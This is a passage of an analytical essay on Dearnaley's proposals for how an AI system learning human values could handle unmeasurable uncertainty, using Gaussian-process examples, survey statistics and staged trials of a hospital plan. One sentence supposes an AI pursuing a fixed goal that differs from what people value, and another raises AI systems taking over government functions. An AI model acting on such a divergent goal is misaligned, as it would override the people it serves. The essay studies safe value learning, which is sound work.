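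The AI would also have to handle what Dearnaley calls Knightian uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between measurable risks and uncertainty that can't be measured, according to *radical uncertainty*, an essay from SUERF, a European finance forum. Dearnaley would have the AI keep a range of priors, update all of them, and rely on a pessimistic member of the range. In the Gaussian-process example with an observation of 2, the two length scales give forecasts of 0.02 and 1.91 at a distance of 3, so a cautious system would use 0.02. If the observation were −2, a system that always assumed the worst would use −1.91. Under Dearnaley's rule it would use −0.02 if 0 is the value that random actions tend to produce. The range still has to be wide enough. If it covered only length scales from 5 to 10, the cautious forecast after an observation of 2 would be 1.67, which is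 far too high if the right length scale is 1.

He then applies this to an AI that tries to learn what people value and act on it. Its model of human preferences, like any scientific model, has a limited range, so it should avoid plans that lead outside that range until it has learned more. Learning more about human values would be in its own interest, since it couldn't safely use its other abilities without that knowledge. He suggests that the pace of AI progress might depend on how fast AI systems can survey people about what they want. On this view, a reward model that fails on unfamiliar inputs has the same problem as any scientific model used outside its range, and people who build capable AI will have to solve it.

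The argument is convincing about whether an AI system could detect its own errors. A system that does good research must have some way of finding out when it is wrong, and there is no obvious reason why this should work for chemistry but never for preferences. The argument is less convincing about how much the system must know in advance. A chemist who overrates a compound finds out when the next test fails, so a researcher can succeed by making many poor guesses and checking them all. But if a plan could do irreversible harm, the system needs to know how wrong it might be before it acts. Dearnaley can reply that choosing safe experiments already requires some of this knowledge. However, most laboratory experiments are harmless whichever hypothesis is true, so success with them is weak evidence of good judgement about dangerous ones.

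Dearnaley considers an AI that becomes good at physics and computing before it is competent at social science. He expects such a system to treat this as an urgent problem and fix it, since improving its own statistics is a task for the hard sciences. This assumes that the AI is trying to learn what people value, rather than pursuing a fixed goal that differs from what they value. He also acknowledged in 2023 that he knew of no way to build all of this from a neural network alone, and suspected that it would also need programs, equations and statistical tools.

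### Questions about value that may have no answer

Another difficulty is that human values may differ from what scientists study. A chemical reaction has a certain yield whether or not anyone has measured it, but there may not yet be a definite answer to how good it would be for people to live as several copies of themselves. People may disagree, and the same person may give different answers depending on how the question is worded and how long they have to think about it.

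Suppose people who answer at once rate such a future at +4 on average, while people who answer after a week of discussion rate it at −4. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 5 and 10,000 people answer in each way, each average has a standard error of 0.05. More answers would make both averages more precise but would not bring them closer together. An analyst could treat the choice between them as one more uncertainty, but that assumes one of them is right. If neither is, there is no true value μ to compare the estimate with, and therefore no σ to estimate.

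This weakens the comparison with science but doesn't refute Dearnaley's practical advice. A system could notice that the answer depends on how it asks, and prefer plans that do well under each answer. Many useful plans would qualify. Dearnaley thinks it might be much easier to learn what costs people would accept for a cure for cancer than how they would want AI systems to take over the functions of government. For plans like the latter, people may have to decide what they value, and an AI system can't reliably predict that decision if it depends on how the discussion goes.

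### Asking people and running small trials

The most direct way to learn about unfamiliar plans is to collect data on them, when their true values can be measured. How much each measurement helps again depends on what we assume about how the values of different plans are related. If a plan's value is a sum over 40 yes-or-no features, 41 well-chosen exact measurements are enough to calculate the value of every possible plan. But if each of the roughly one trillion combinations of features can affect value in its own way, measuring one doesn't help predict the others.

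People can also share a misconception about something they have never experienced, and asking more people won't remove it. Their ratings are subject to the optimizer's curse too, so the plan with the best rating may have received it because its description was misleading.

Small trials help because they produce real outcomes. In the Gaussian-process example, a trial at a distance of 1 is a cautious step toward a plan at a distance of 3. The trial reduces the standard deviation at 3 from 0.29 to 0.04 if the length scale is 10, but only from 1.00 to 0.99 if the length scale is 1. It also helps show which length scale is right, at least nearby, so a series of small steps is safer than one large one.

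The hospital plan shows how much a trial can be worth. Adopting the plan everywhere had an expected value of −5.5. Suppose a trial at a hundredth of the scale, with an expected loss of about 0.06, always reveals whether the plan will fail. If the country then adopts the plan everywhere only when the trial succeeds, the expected value rises to about +4.4.

But some harms appear only after many years, or only once everyone has adopted a plan. If the trial catches only half of failing plans, a plan that passes still has about a 5% chance of failing, and its expected value is −0.5. Passing the trial would justify going ahead only if the trial caught more than 55% of failing plans. To measure the share it catches, someone would need a record of similar plans that failed at full scale.
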